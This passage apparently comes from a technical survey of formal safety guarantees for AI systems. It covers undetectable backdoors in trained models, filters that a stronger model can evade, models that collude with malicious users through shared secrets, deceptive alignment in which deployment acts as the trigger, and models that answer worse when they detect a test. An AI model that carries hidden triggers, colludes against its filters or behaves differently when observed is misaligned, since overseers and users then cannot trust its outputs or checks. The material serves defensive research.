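If ε = 0.001 and the detector never flags the reference's responses, the harm rate is at most 1% for κ = 10 and 10% for κ = 100. At κ = 1,000 the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. If the detector flags one in 1,000 of the reference's responses, this happens at κ = 500. The probability that an attacker who collects $k$ responses gets at least one harmful one is at most $k\kappa(r+\varepsilon)$, so ten-fold influence over the inputs and 100 attempts also make the bound uninformative.

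Some attacks fit this model well. If an attacker draws $N$ prompts from ordinary traffic, tries them all and keeps the most damaging, no prompt becomes more than $N$ times as likely, because it must first be among the $N$ drawn. So κ is at most $N$, however the attacker chooses. But an attacker who writes a prompt directly raises its probability to 1. If that prompt makes up one in a million ordinary inputs, κ is a million, and if it never occurs in ordinary traffic, κ is infinite. A bound on an average allows the model to fail every time on rare inputs, and an attacker who knows such inputs, perhaps from having planted a backdoor, can send only those. A bound that covers freely chosen prompts has to come from a game in which the attacker writes the prompt, as in the definition by Villa and colleagues.

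The limit also applies only to the total harm rate, not to the excess over the reference. Suppose the detector flags 1% of the reference's responses on every kind of input, but flags 2% of the system's responses on half the inputs and none on the other half. The system's average is also 1%, so the detector has no advantage. An attacker who sends only the first half has κ = 2. The harm rate rises to 2%, which is within the limit, but the detector's advantage rises to 0.01 because the excess on the first half is no longer offset by the shortfall on the second. If ε is 0.001, this advantage exceeds $\kappa\varepsilon$, which is 0.002.

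### Putting the reweighting in the class

A developer can prevent this cancellation by adding suitable tests to the class in advance. Write $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ for the factor by which each input becomes more or less likely. For a predictor, the average error on the new inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[y-p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,(y-p(x))].$$

The right-hand side is a multiaccuracy condition on the old inputs. Weightings in the class lie between −1 and 1, so the class should include $w(x)/\kappa$. If the predictor is multiaccurate for that weighting with error ε, its average error on the new inputs is at most $\kappa\varepsilon$. For a system compared with a reference, the class should contain each test multiplied by this weighting, and the excess harm rate is then also at most $\kappa\varepsilon$.

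*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) applies this connection to a problem in statistics. Researchers have outcomes from one population, such as the patients in a large medical study, and want to estimate the average outcome in many others, such as the patients of different hospitals. The usual method is propensity scoring, which estimates how likely a person with given characteristics is to come from the study rather than the hospital, and then reweights the study's patients to resemble the hospital's. The reweighting has to be redone for each new hospital.

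Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on the study, and each hospital averages the predictions over its own patients. They call a predictor universally adaptable if, for every target population, this estimate is nearly as accurate as propensity scoring with any score from a chosen family. A predictor has this property if it is multicalibrated over a class that contains the odds ratios from those scores. These odds ratios are the weightings $w$ up to a constant. The developer only needs to know in advance a family of ways in which the target population might differ from the study population.

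The earlier predictor of errors in medical and legal answers shows how much the guarantee depends on that family. In its last variant, a prediction of 0.50 for everything passed all four group tests, although the true error rate was 0.90 for medical answers without a source and legal answers with one, and 0.10 for the other two kinds. If the share of medical questions rises from 50% to 90% and the mix within each subject stays the same, the weighting depends only on the subject, so the class covers it and the true average is still 0.50. If instead 80% of the questions become medical ones whose answers have no source, with the rest spread evenly over the other three cells, the true average rises to about 0.79 while the predicted average stays at 0.50. The prediction is wrong even though κ is only 3.2, because the class contains no test for that combination.

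This protection has two further conditions. First, the relation between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, so the protection fails if the attacker changes something that affects the outcome but is not recorded in the inputs. Second, the new inputs must have had nonzero probability under the old distribution, because reweighting past data cannot cover a kind of prompt that never appeared in it.

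The earlier calculation for medical prompts also applies to an attacker who filters prompts. If the attacker keeps a fraction $a$ of ordinary prompts, and the class contains the harm detector restricted to those prompts, the excess harm rate on them is at most $\varepsilon/a$. To exceed that rate, the attacker must keep a smaller fraction of prompts or use a filter too complex for the class.

A developer can also prepare for a larger κ by requiring a smaller initial error, but this takes much more data and may take a much larger predictor. To limit a predictor's average error to 0.01 for κ = 100, the developer needs ε = 0.0001. Multiaccuracy then takes on the order of 100 million examples, and the regularity lemma's bound on the predictor's size is 100 million times the size of the tests. The factor κ corresponds to $2^j$ when Trevisan and colleagues simulate a source in which no string is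 more than $2^j$ times as likely as in the uniform distribution. An error of ε in the lemma becomes $2^j\varepsilon$ for the source.

### Advice that reaches both sides

The discussion so far has treated the attacker's strength as separate from the system under attack, but a capable AI system may itself give attackers abilities they lacked. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but listed some when the user claimed to be the target and asked what to expect.

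The model is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker who both know the payoffs but may be unable to compute their best strategies. Both players can solve systems of linear equations and other problems that are easy to split among many processors. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice, but it cannot tell the players apart, so both see what it says.

Finding an optimal strategy from scratch in such a game is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Given the defender's optimal strategy, however, the attacker's follows quickly. The attacker finds which attacks do best against that strategy, then solves one system of linear equations for the mix of those attacks that leaves the defender indifferent between the defences in use. In the game with two filters and two attacks, for example, public advice to choose a filter by flipping a fair coin reveals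 that both attacks do equally well. The attacker can then work out that a fair coin is the best reply for them too. (The argument excludes games with coincidental ties among best responses.)

Mattsson and colleagues conclude that three properties cannot hold together if the attacker is at least as capable as the defender. The properties are that the advice always lets the defender compute an optimal strategy, that it leaves the attacker unable to compute one in at least one game, and that both players receive the same advice. The conflict is interesting only if the players could not solve these games without the advice, which depends on a widely believed but unproved separation between complexity classes.

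A second example uses a harder problem. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker strikes one target with half the guards' total strength. Deciding whether the guards can be split into two groups of equal strength is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in general. If such a split exists, the attacker should strike the first target two thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. Anyone who knows the defender's optimal strategy can tell which case holds.

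The theorem shows that the attacker learns something, but it does not show that the defender ends up worse off than without the AI. In a zero-sum game, an optimal strategy guarantees the defender the value of the game against any opponent, however strong or well advised. Public advice can only remove the extra gains the defender would have made from the attacker's mistakes. People who never receive the advice or cannot follow it are in greater danger, because they face an improved attacker without having improved themselves.

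When the players lack information instead of computing power, the result depends on what the AI reveals. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places and each player picks one of them. A player who alone picks the right place gets the whole treasure. If both pick the same place, each gets half, even if the place is wrong. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If only the defender knows the location, the defender expects three quarters, but if both know it, each expects half again. In another game, there are four equally likely situations, and knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. Revealing every situation leaves the defender with an expected payoff of 1/2, while revealing only the two that help the defender raises it to 3/4. Computing the best policy for what to reveal is NP-hard even in some restricted games.

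A well-meaning AI adviser can make the defender worse off in games that are not zero-sum. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who cannot tell which makes a minor attack that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. If the AI can prove that the defender is strong, it will do so whenever that is true, which prevents the attack and raises the defender's payoff to 3. But when the AI stays silent, the attacker can then infer that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. An AI that could commit in advance to staying silent would avoid this loss.

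Mattsson and colleagues consider ways to give up one of the three properties. Developers could vet users, as they already do for early access to some frontier models, or have the AI ask follow-up questions that a real target could answer more easily than an attacker. Attackers can invent experiences or behave well for a while, so these measures help only to the extent that the AI can check the answers or that imitation is difficult or expensive. Developers could also make the advice less precise for everyone, but this would make it less useful to honest users, which competition discourages. If the advice stays public and precise, a safety claim about attackers limited to small circuits needs to let those circuits call the public model.

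## Failures that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs that carry a trigger. It gives whoever planted it an advantage like that of the secret key in the earlier cipher example, which put its holder outside the class without any extra computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor so well that the model passes every efficient test and still fails whenever the trainer chooses.

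### Backdoors that no efficient inspector detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications. But the company could keep a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

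A backdoored training procedure returns a classifier and a key that lets anyone who has it change the classification of any input by altering the input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a given classifier came from this procedure or from the honest one that the client asked for.

If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier that the inspector can only query. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Using the backdoor also does not reveal the key, so a bank that collected several fraudulent applications could not work out how to make another.

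If the inspector can also read the weights and the training data, the proofs cover two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. They assume that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or to find a hidden cluster in a random graph. In these results, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and changes only how the random numbers are chosen.

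Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that small changes to an input could never fool. If that method had an undetectable backdoor, a trainer could produce a classifier that small changes can fool on every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a perfectly robust one.

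### Backdoors that unlimited computing power does not expose

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, criticise the earlier results for inspectors with full access. The results do not cover deep networks, and for one of the two kinds of model, someone without the key can efficiently do more damage than the key allows. Their own theorem covers deep networks and inspectors with unlimited computing power, but only under three conditions:

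- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, which reduces $n$ values to a smaller number $m$. Training never changes this layer.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor. This excludes the common ReLU activation and any later layer that reduces the number of values.
- The inputs are integers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

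The transformers behind current language models do not meet these conditions. Anyone who holds the backdoor key can take any input and find another that the network maps to almost the same output. This could cause a false match in a system that compares images.

The statistical distance between planted and honest networks, with every weight visible, is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. An efficient test can achieve an advantage of that order, and unlimited computing power improves on it by at most a logarithmic factor. If the first layer reduces a million values to 10,000, the distance is about 0.1. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the key can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those the key provides. The gap is a factor of at least about

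$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

divided by the distortion of the later layers. In the example this is $10^{25}$ before that division, again leaving out constants and smaller factors.

The experiments do not test this theorem at a realistic size. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduces 784 values to 256. This makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the key produced outputs 200 to 400 million times closer than the best of three search methods could. A backdoor that strong is not statistically hidden at this size, and it is an open question whether efficient tests could detect it.

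Someone with unlimited computing power could still exploit the network by searching exhaustively for a pair of inputs with nearly identical outputs. The same search would nearly always succeed on an honest network. Every planted network contains such a pair, so if honest networks often lacked one, checking for it would tell the two apart. The backdoor therefore changes almost nothing in the network itself, but it ensures that somebody knows about a weakness the network would almost certainly have had anyway. A small distance from a trusted reference does not make a network safe if the reference has the same weakness.

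### The test that contains the key

A safety claim for the bank might be that no circuit up to a given size can distinguish the company's classifier from a robust one, even with queries. But a circuit can have the key built in. Such a circuit alters an application as the key directs, queries the classifier on both versions and outputs 1 if the decisions differ. It always outputs 1 for the backdoored classifier and never for a perfectly robust one, so its advantage is 1. The circuit can also be small, whereas the test in the earlier hash-function counterexample had to be larger than the system.

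This does not contradict the cryptographic theorem, because the order of choices differs. In the theorem, the inspector fixes a test before the trainer draws a random key, and no efficient test does well on average over the keys. The bank's claim concerns one finished classifier and every circuit in the class, including the one that contains that classifier's key. That circuit makes the claim false, but nobody without the key can efficiently discover this.

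Even the test with the key has almost no advantage if it can only read records of ordinary applications and decisions, because altered applications almost never occur by chance.

A model's indistinguishability from a safe one is reassuring only if the adversary class includes someone who holds the backdoor's trigger and can use it. An unqualified equilibrium claim has the same weakness, because a training adversary without the key would never find the trigger, so training could settle with the backdoor intact. A guarantee against every possible adversary would rule out the backdoor, but no efficient inspection of the finished model could establish that guarantee. If the trainer might be an attacker, some of the evidence must come from beyond the model itself, such as from control over the training process.

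### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers often place a filter in front of a model to block harmful prompts. Here indistinguishability works against the defender. Suppose no filter in a class can distinguish a source of harmful prompts from a source of innocent ones with an advantage above ε. Then every filter $F$ in the class satisfies

$$\Pr[F \text{ blocks a harmful prompt}] \le \Pr[F \text{ blocks an innocent prompt}] + \varepsilon.$$

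If a filter may block at most 1% of innocent prompts and ε is 0.001, it stops at most 1.1% of the harmful ones.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this situation can arise. Its main theorem states that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The harmful source takes about as much computation to run as the innocent one. The developer may query the model while training the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights when in use. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors.

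Two variants cover every polynomial-time filter, including filters slower than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with malicious users, either through a shared secret or through a public encryption key that the model has. Another theorem shows that filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail, if there are text watermarks that survive the same kinds of edits.

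Filters that check the model's answers have more information, and they are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues therefore consider harms that neither the model nor the filter can check directly. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. In this setting, a filter can fail even if it has more computing time than the model.

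These theorems show that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the ones they construct may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, which do not show that filters fail on the models developers train. But a good record against known attacks can't show that a weaker filter will protect an untrusted model, and any guarantee also needs an assumption about the model.

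The main theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, but the developer then has to make the filter itself trustworthy. Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone would still use the untrusted model if a trusted one of equal ability were available. The theorem does not cover a monitor that reads the model's internal computation either, because the model has already done the work that the filter did not have time to do.

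### Whether training could produce such failures

Someone has to plant all the backdoors above deliberately, and some ways of planting them do not work. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker labels examples according to a hidden rule for which inputs count as triggers. If training on these examples installs the rule, then training is a way of learning it, and a defender with as many labelled examples could recover the rule by running the same training. Training cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

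Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker installed an easily learned rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both accuracies stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing. The attacked models had memorised much of their training data but had not learned a rule that worked on new inputs.

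The argument requires the defender to have representative examples of triggered inputs, and getting them may be the hardest part. Kaneko also tried to find them by searching the attacked model. This worked, with some extra data, when the trigger consisted of a few required strings, but with ten strings most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The theorem is about recovering the rule, so it gives no way to detect a backdoor that nobody has seen triggered.

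Bogdanov and colleagues show that ordinary training can leave failures that no efficient test can find. No efficient attacker can find them either. The greater worry is that a trigger could occur without anyone looking for it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model cooperates when it detects cues that it is in training and stops when they are missing, so deployment itself would be the trigger.

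Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, so that inspectors cannot work out how it reaches its answers. A developer would still have the complete record of training, which might be enough to identify the trigger.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

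Instead of searching for a backdoor in advance, a defender can examine each input as it comes. Christiano and colleagues define when this is possible through a game over a family of yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function $f$ from the family.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the family. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
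4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, including the function's full description, and has to say which.

The family is defendable if the defender can win with high probability. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the original and altered functions interchangeable.

A defender with unlimited computing power has a chance of losing that is at best proportional to $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension, and capped at the 1/2 of a pure guess. To achieve this, the defender learns a fresh function from about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples labelled by the function it received, then compares the two functions on the suspicious input. A sample of that size probably misses the altered inputs, so the fresh function behaves like the original. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority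 vote. With $d$ = 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 examples, and the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

This strategy can take exponential time. A family that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient defence, provided ε is small enough. But for the family of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. That result assumes the existence of one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that two programs with the same behaviour look alike.

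Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and only one in $2^k$ random inputs follows a given path of $k$ questions. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and ε is $2^{-60}$. If the original and altered trees give different answers on the trigger, they also differ on every other input that follows the same two paths. The two paths must therefore contain at least 60 questions in total, so one has at least 30. The chance that a random trigger follows a path that long in the original tree is at most one in a million. A defender can reject any input that takes 30 or more questions.

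This defence examines how the function computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising against deceptive alignment than learning a replacement function. Learning might produce another deceptive model, since a similar process produced the first. The trigger in deceptive alignment is also not chosen at random, so the theorems do not carry over directly. AISI describes it as a central open problem to find a natural family of functions that can be efficiently defended but not efficiently learned. It also asks whether backdoors would remain hard to detect in models made of small circuits that call learned functions.

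### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The 2022 paper considers three ways to neutralise an undetectable backdoor. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers it used, and it would not help a client who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. The client could train the model a little further, but the backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this. The client could also add random noise to each input, but this works only if there is a reliable limit on how much the trigger changes an input.

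In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a way to remove a backdoor without detecting it, which they compare to washing germs off one's hands. They use the untrusted model to produce a new one that is essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the trainer supplied, so the trainer's backdoor key becomes almost useless. The client can check the supplied model's accuracy with a modest number of examples, so the only security assumption concerns the data.

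Their simplest method applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers and the inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region. To predict the answer for an input, the client picks two random points on a line through that input, each of which looks like an ordinary input on its own. The client queries the untrusted model at both points and uses the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. An accurate model can be wrong on only a small share of ordinary inputs, so most of the model's answers are sound even if an attacker chose the original input. Adding noise to the input is a weaker defense because it queries only nearby points, and an attacker can corrupt all of those at once.

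This method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with $n$. But extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 numbers per input, the supplied model must usually be accurate to within 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the final answer. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that allowed error. A second version removes this bias on average if the noise in the true data is harmless. The method also extends to polynomials, but the magnification grows quickly, reaching around 700 million, ignoring constants, for degree 3 and 100 numbers.

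A third method produces a complete clean model when the inputs are uniformly random bits. It applies when the true answer is close to a weighted sum of parity patterns, none of which has a very small weight. Each pattern records whether a certain set of input bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The client uses the untrusted model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. An attacker can't hide an important pattern without making the model noticeably less accurate. For decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of inputs, the method takes polynomial time, whereas the standard method for learning them from random examples takes more than polynomial time.

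For these problems, the client can get a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's computing power or on who holds the key, but only if the client knows in advance what form the true answer takes. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems. They have no method for tasks such as writing text, where nobody knows a simple formula for the right answer.

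## Choosing the class

None of the theorems so far determines which tests belong in the class, so a developer who writes a safety claim has to decide. The developer can start from what people will do with the system's output, the resources of likely attackers, the system's own abilities, or what mathematicians can prove. These starting points lead to very different classes, and some claims need more than one.

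### Tests that a proof or a decision needs

If a proof relies on indistinguishability, the class must include every function to which the proof applies it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' soundness proof for prover-estimator debate uses two functions in each round. The first is the prover's reward. The second multiplies the prover's verdict on the estimator's probability for a sub-claim (1, 0 or −1) by 1 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if not. If this product has almost the same average under the estimator's probabilities as under the true answers, the prover cannot tell in which direction the estimator has erred. Adding the reward from the opening draw gives $2d+1$ functions for a debate with $d$ levels, which explains the factor of $2d+1$ in the earlier error bound.

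The class in the proof is much broader, since it contains all circuits up to a certain size that call the prover a few times. The bound on the estimator's size does not depend on the number of tests, so broadening the class in this way does not increase it. In an earlier construction by Dwork and others, the size grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. For neural-network debaters, that logarithm is about as large as their number of weights.

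A system often outputs a probability that other people will act on, each with their own loss function $\ell(a,y)$, which measures how bad action $a$ is when the outcome is $y$. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for a whole family of loss functions. Anyone whose loss function is in the family can take the action with the lowest expected loss under the predictions and do almost as well as with the best rule in some benchmark class. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proved that a multicalibrated predictor has this property for convex losses that do not change too steeply, even if nobody knew the losses during training.

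Gopalan and colleagues derive the tests directly from the losses. Let $k(p)$ be the action with the lowest expected cost when the probability is $p$, and let $c(x)$ be the action that a benchmark rule would take. The test computes

$$u = \ell(k(p(x)),\,y) - \ell(c(x),\,y),$$

which is the extra cost of following the predictor instead of the rule. If the outcomes really followed the predictions, the average of $u$ could not be above 0, because $k$ picks the best action for those predictions. A predictor that passes this test with error ε therefore costs at most ε more than the rule on real outcomes. The class needs one such test for each pair of a loss and a benchmark rule. This is sufficient but sometimes more than necessary, since Gopalan and colleagues also show that some omnipredictors fail tests of this kind.

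Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, work with two simpler kinds of test. One kind checks whether predictions below a given threshold are right on average. The other is a multiaccuracy condition with the weighting

$$\ell(f(x),1) - \ell(f(x),0),$$

which measures how much more the action of benchmark rule $f$ costs if the outcome is 1. These tests need only the $\log T/\varepsilon^2$ rate, not the higher one for multicalibration, and the method does not randomise its predictions. Noarov and Roth point out that random predictions make auditing harder and can treat two identical people differently.

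Decision calibration starts from the number of available actions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor decision calibrated for a family of losses if every decision maker in the family can work out, from the predictions alone, their average loss under their own best rule and under the best rule of anyone else in the family. As a result, nobody can do better by borrowing another member's rule, and everyone knows their average loss in advance, which is useful when outcomes arrive late or never.

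Zhao and colleagues show that older definitions of calibration correspond to decision calibration for particular families of losses. One common definition requires a classifier's most likely label to be correct as often as its stated probability implies. This is decision calibration for people who either accept that label or answer "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. Calibration of the full list of probabilities corresponds to all possible losses, and the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of labels. If decision makers choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and labels.

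A hospital example in the calibration tutorial by Collina and colleagues shows how small the class can be. A model might predict a patient's vital signs, laboratory values and organ function over the next 24 hours, and ensuring that the predictions match the outcomes in every respect would take an enormous number of tests. But a doctor choosing between antibiotics, surgery and no intervention needs only one test per action, checking that the predictions are right on average over the patients for whom the predictions favour that action. If the predictions pass, antibiotics are the best choice on average for the patients the doctor gives them to.

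A class chosen this way fails when the use changes. If the hospital adds a fourth treatment, no test covers the new decision. The definition by Zhao and colleagues also assumes that the decision depends only on the prediction, but a doctor can see the patient too. An attacker might use the output for something other than the decisions the developer had in mind.

### A budget for the attacker

Cryptographers usually choose the class by limiting the attacker's resources. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) uses concrete security, which replaces growth rates with actual numbers. It defines an advantage function as the largest advantage of any adversary that stays within given limits on running time, the number and total length of messages it can have encrypted, and the number and total length of ciphertexts it can have decrypted.

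Earlier work limited only running time, since an adversary cannot make more queries than it has time for. Bellare and colleagues limit queries and running time separately because obtaining genuine messages with their encryptions is usually harder than computing on one's own machine. They also count the length of the adversary's program as part of its running time, so a long list of stored answers uses up the allowed time.

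Their analysis of CBC, a common way to encrypt long messages with a cipher that works on short blocks, shows why the separation matters. After an adversary has seen $m$ blocks of $l$ bits, its advantage is at most

$$2\varepsilon' + \frac{m^2 - m}{2^{l}},$$

where ε′ is the largest advantage that an adversary with similar resources has against the cipher itself. The last term remains even if the cipher is perfect. With 64-bit blocks, it is about one in a million after 4 million blocks (32 megabytes) and reaches 1 after about 4.3 billion blocks (34 gigabytes). A user can keep the term small by changing the key often, whereas no user can control how fast the attacker's computer is.

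Villa and colleagues' security game for AI systems specifies what the attacker can see and change, but it allows any polynomial running time. The closest thing to a published set of attacker budgets comes from work on preventing theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five tiers of attackers, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses them for the theft of research ideas.

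| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Attempts for that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | 200,000 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | 2 million |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders also have access | 200 million |
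| OC4 | 100 | One year | $10 million | State resources | 2 billion |
| OC5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State access developed over decades | 200 billion |

The last column is our addition to the published tiers. It uses RAND's 2024 estimate that running a frontier model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and assumes the attacker spends the whole budget on 1,000-token attempts. Even an attacker in the lowest tier could then collect 200,000 outputs. The earlier limit of $k\varepsilon$ on what $k$ outputs reveal would rule out nothing unless ε were below 0.000005, and at a rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$, achieving that takes about 40 billion labelled examples. Restricting the number of attempts is much easier. If each attacker gets only 100, an ε of 0.001 gives a limit of 0.1, although an attacker can evade the restriction by using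 many accounts.

The tiers only loosely fit a claim about model outputs. RAND calls them thresholds along a continuum and excludes misuse of a model's ordinary interface, which is how most attackers would try to get harmful answers. RAND also defines the tiers in terms of people, months and dollars, which nobody can reliably convert into circuit sizes.

Experts surveyed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several methods of theft as feasible even for the lowest tier of attacker, including tricking employees and exploiting exposed passwords, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. For AI outputs, the equivalent is an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger or has copied a working prompt. A limit on computing time excludes neither, so the claim has to specify what attackers may know as well as how much computing time they have.

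### Circuits that may call the model

A fixed size limit becomes less demanding as AI systems improve, because a circuit that once seemed large may be tiny compared with the next model. AISI proposes a way around this under the heading "Small Circuits on Top of Heuristic Functions". It expects that researchers may understand how the parts of a model fit together before they understand the parts. They could then describe the model as a small circuit that calls learned functions as black boxes.

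If the tests in the class can query the model, they improve as the model does, as in prover-estimator debate. A circuit of 1,000 gates cannot determine on its own whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, but it can query a model that can answer chemistry questions and combine the replies. AISI notes that similar formal models have been useful in the theory of differential privacy and statistical fairness.

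AISI is interested in small circuits for two further reasons. First, most encryption methods need large circuits, so AISI asks whether backdoors would stay hidden in small-circuit models. Second, a small circuit that calls the model might be able to construct the situations in which the model would behave badly, and developers could then include those situations in training.

The main objection, which Irving accepted in the case of debate, is that the attacker may have a different model. Suppose the defender's model cannot decode a certain cipher but a rival company's model can. A test that calls the rival model even once is then outside the class, however few gates it has.

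A developer can partly answer the objection by letting the circuits call every public model available on a given date. This covers those models but not private ones or later releases. It also does not help if the models all miss the same things, or if a model gives worse answers when it detects that it is being used in a test.

### What can be proved

For some very weak classes, guarantees need no unproved assumption. The best-known concern computation with very little memory. L is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the set it can solve with the same memory if it may also toss coins and occasionally be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof that L = BPL, so coin tosses add no power to such computations (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

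That result replaces randomised algorithms with ordinary ones. Goldreich describes generators that fool every small-memory test, but the result does not by itself provide one. The class is a problem for safety because it is so weak. For an input of a billion bits, logarithmic memory holds only a fixed number of 30-bit numbers. A test can use them to count words or keep its place in a text, but anyone with a laptop has far more memory.

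Cryptographic guarantees against all tests of polynomial size rest on unproved assumptions. For example, the bound for CBC is useful only if ε′ is small, and nobody has proved this for any practical cipher. But some guarantees against large classes need no such assumption. The correction algorithm for multiaccuracy and the lemma behind prover-estimator debate both cover all circuits of a chosen size, because the predictor may be larger than the tests. An assumption is needed when a system has to fool tests much larger than itself, as a pseudorandom generator does, or when a claim relies on attackers being unable to find a weakness that exists.

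A developer who chooses the class by what can be proved about it risks proving a guarantee against attackers who do not exist. Considering what is provable works better as a check on a class chosen for other reasons, because it shows which parts of the claim depend on an assumption that could be false.

### Too few tests or too many

If the class is too small, the system can pass while doing harm that no test measures, as with the image generator that memorised its training data. A larger class requires more examples and a larger predictor, and it makes violations harder to find. Gopalan and Hu note that the available data and computing power determine which groups a developer can include in multicalibration.

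A guarantee against a large class can also require a system to match the reference in ways that don't matter for safety. Suppose the trusted reference is a panel of experts whose answers are about 300 words long, and the system gives equally safe answers in 100 words. A small circuit that measures length can distinguish the two almost every time, so the system can't meet a guarantee against all circuits of that size unless it copies the experts' style and their recognisable mistakes. Broad classes suit references that a system should match in every respect, such as the outcomes that a predictor forecasts. When the reference is only a standard of safety, the class should consist of tests for harm.

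### A harm monitor from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and flags suspicious responses with a filter that takes little compute. A monitor then estimates the probability that an expert would call each flagged response harmful. About 20% of flagged responses are harmful. In terms of the five parts of a claim, the reference is the experts' labels, the input distribution is the flagged responses, and the tests take the response, the monitor's estimate and the label as input.

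The businesses that use the chatbot can show a response, send it to a human reviewer or block it. For one of them, showing a harmful response costs 1, a review costs 0.05 and blocking a harmless response costs 0.2. It minimizes its expected cost by showing responses that the monitor estimates are at most 5% likely to be harmful, blocking those above 75% and reviewing the rest. Other businesses have different costs, but they will also compare the estimate with thresholds. The class therefore has one test for each whole percentage from 0 to 100. Each test checks whether the responses with estimates up to that percentage are harmful as often as the monitor predicts.

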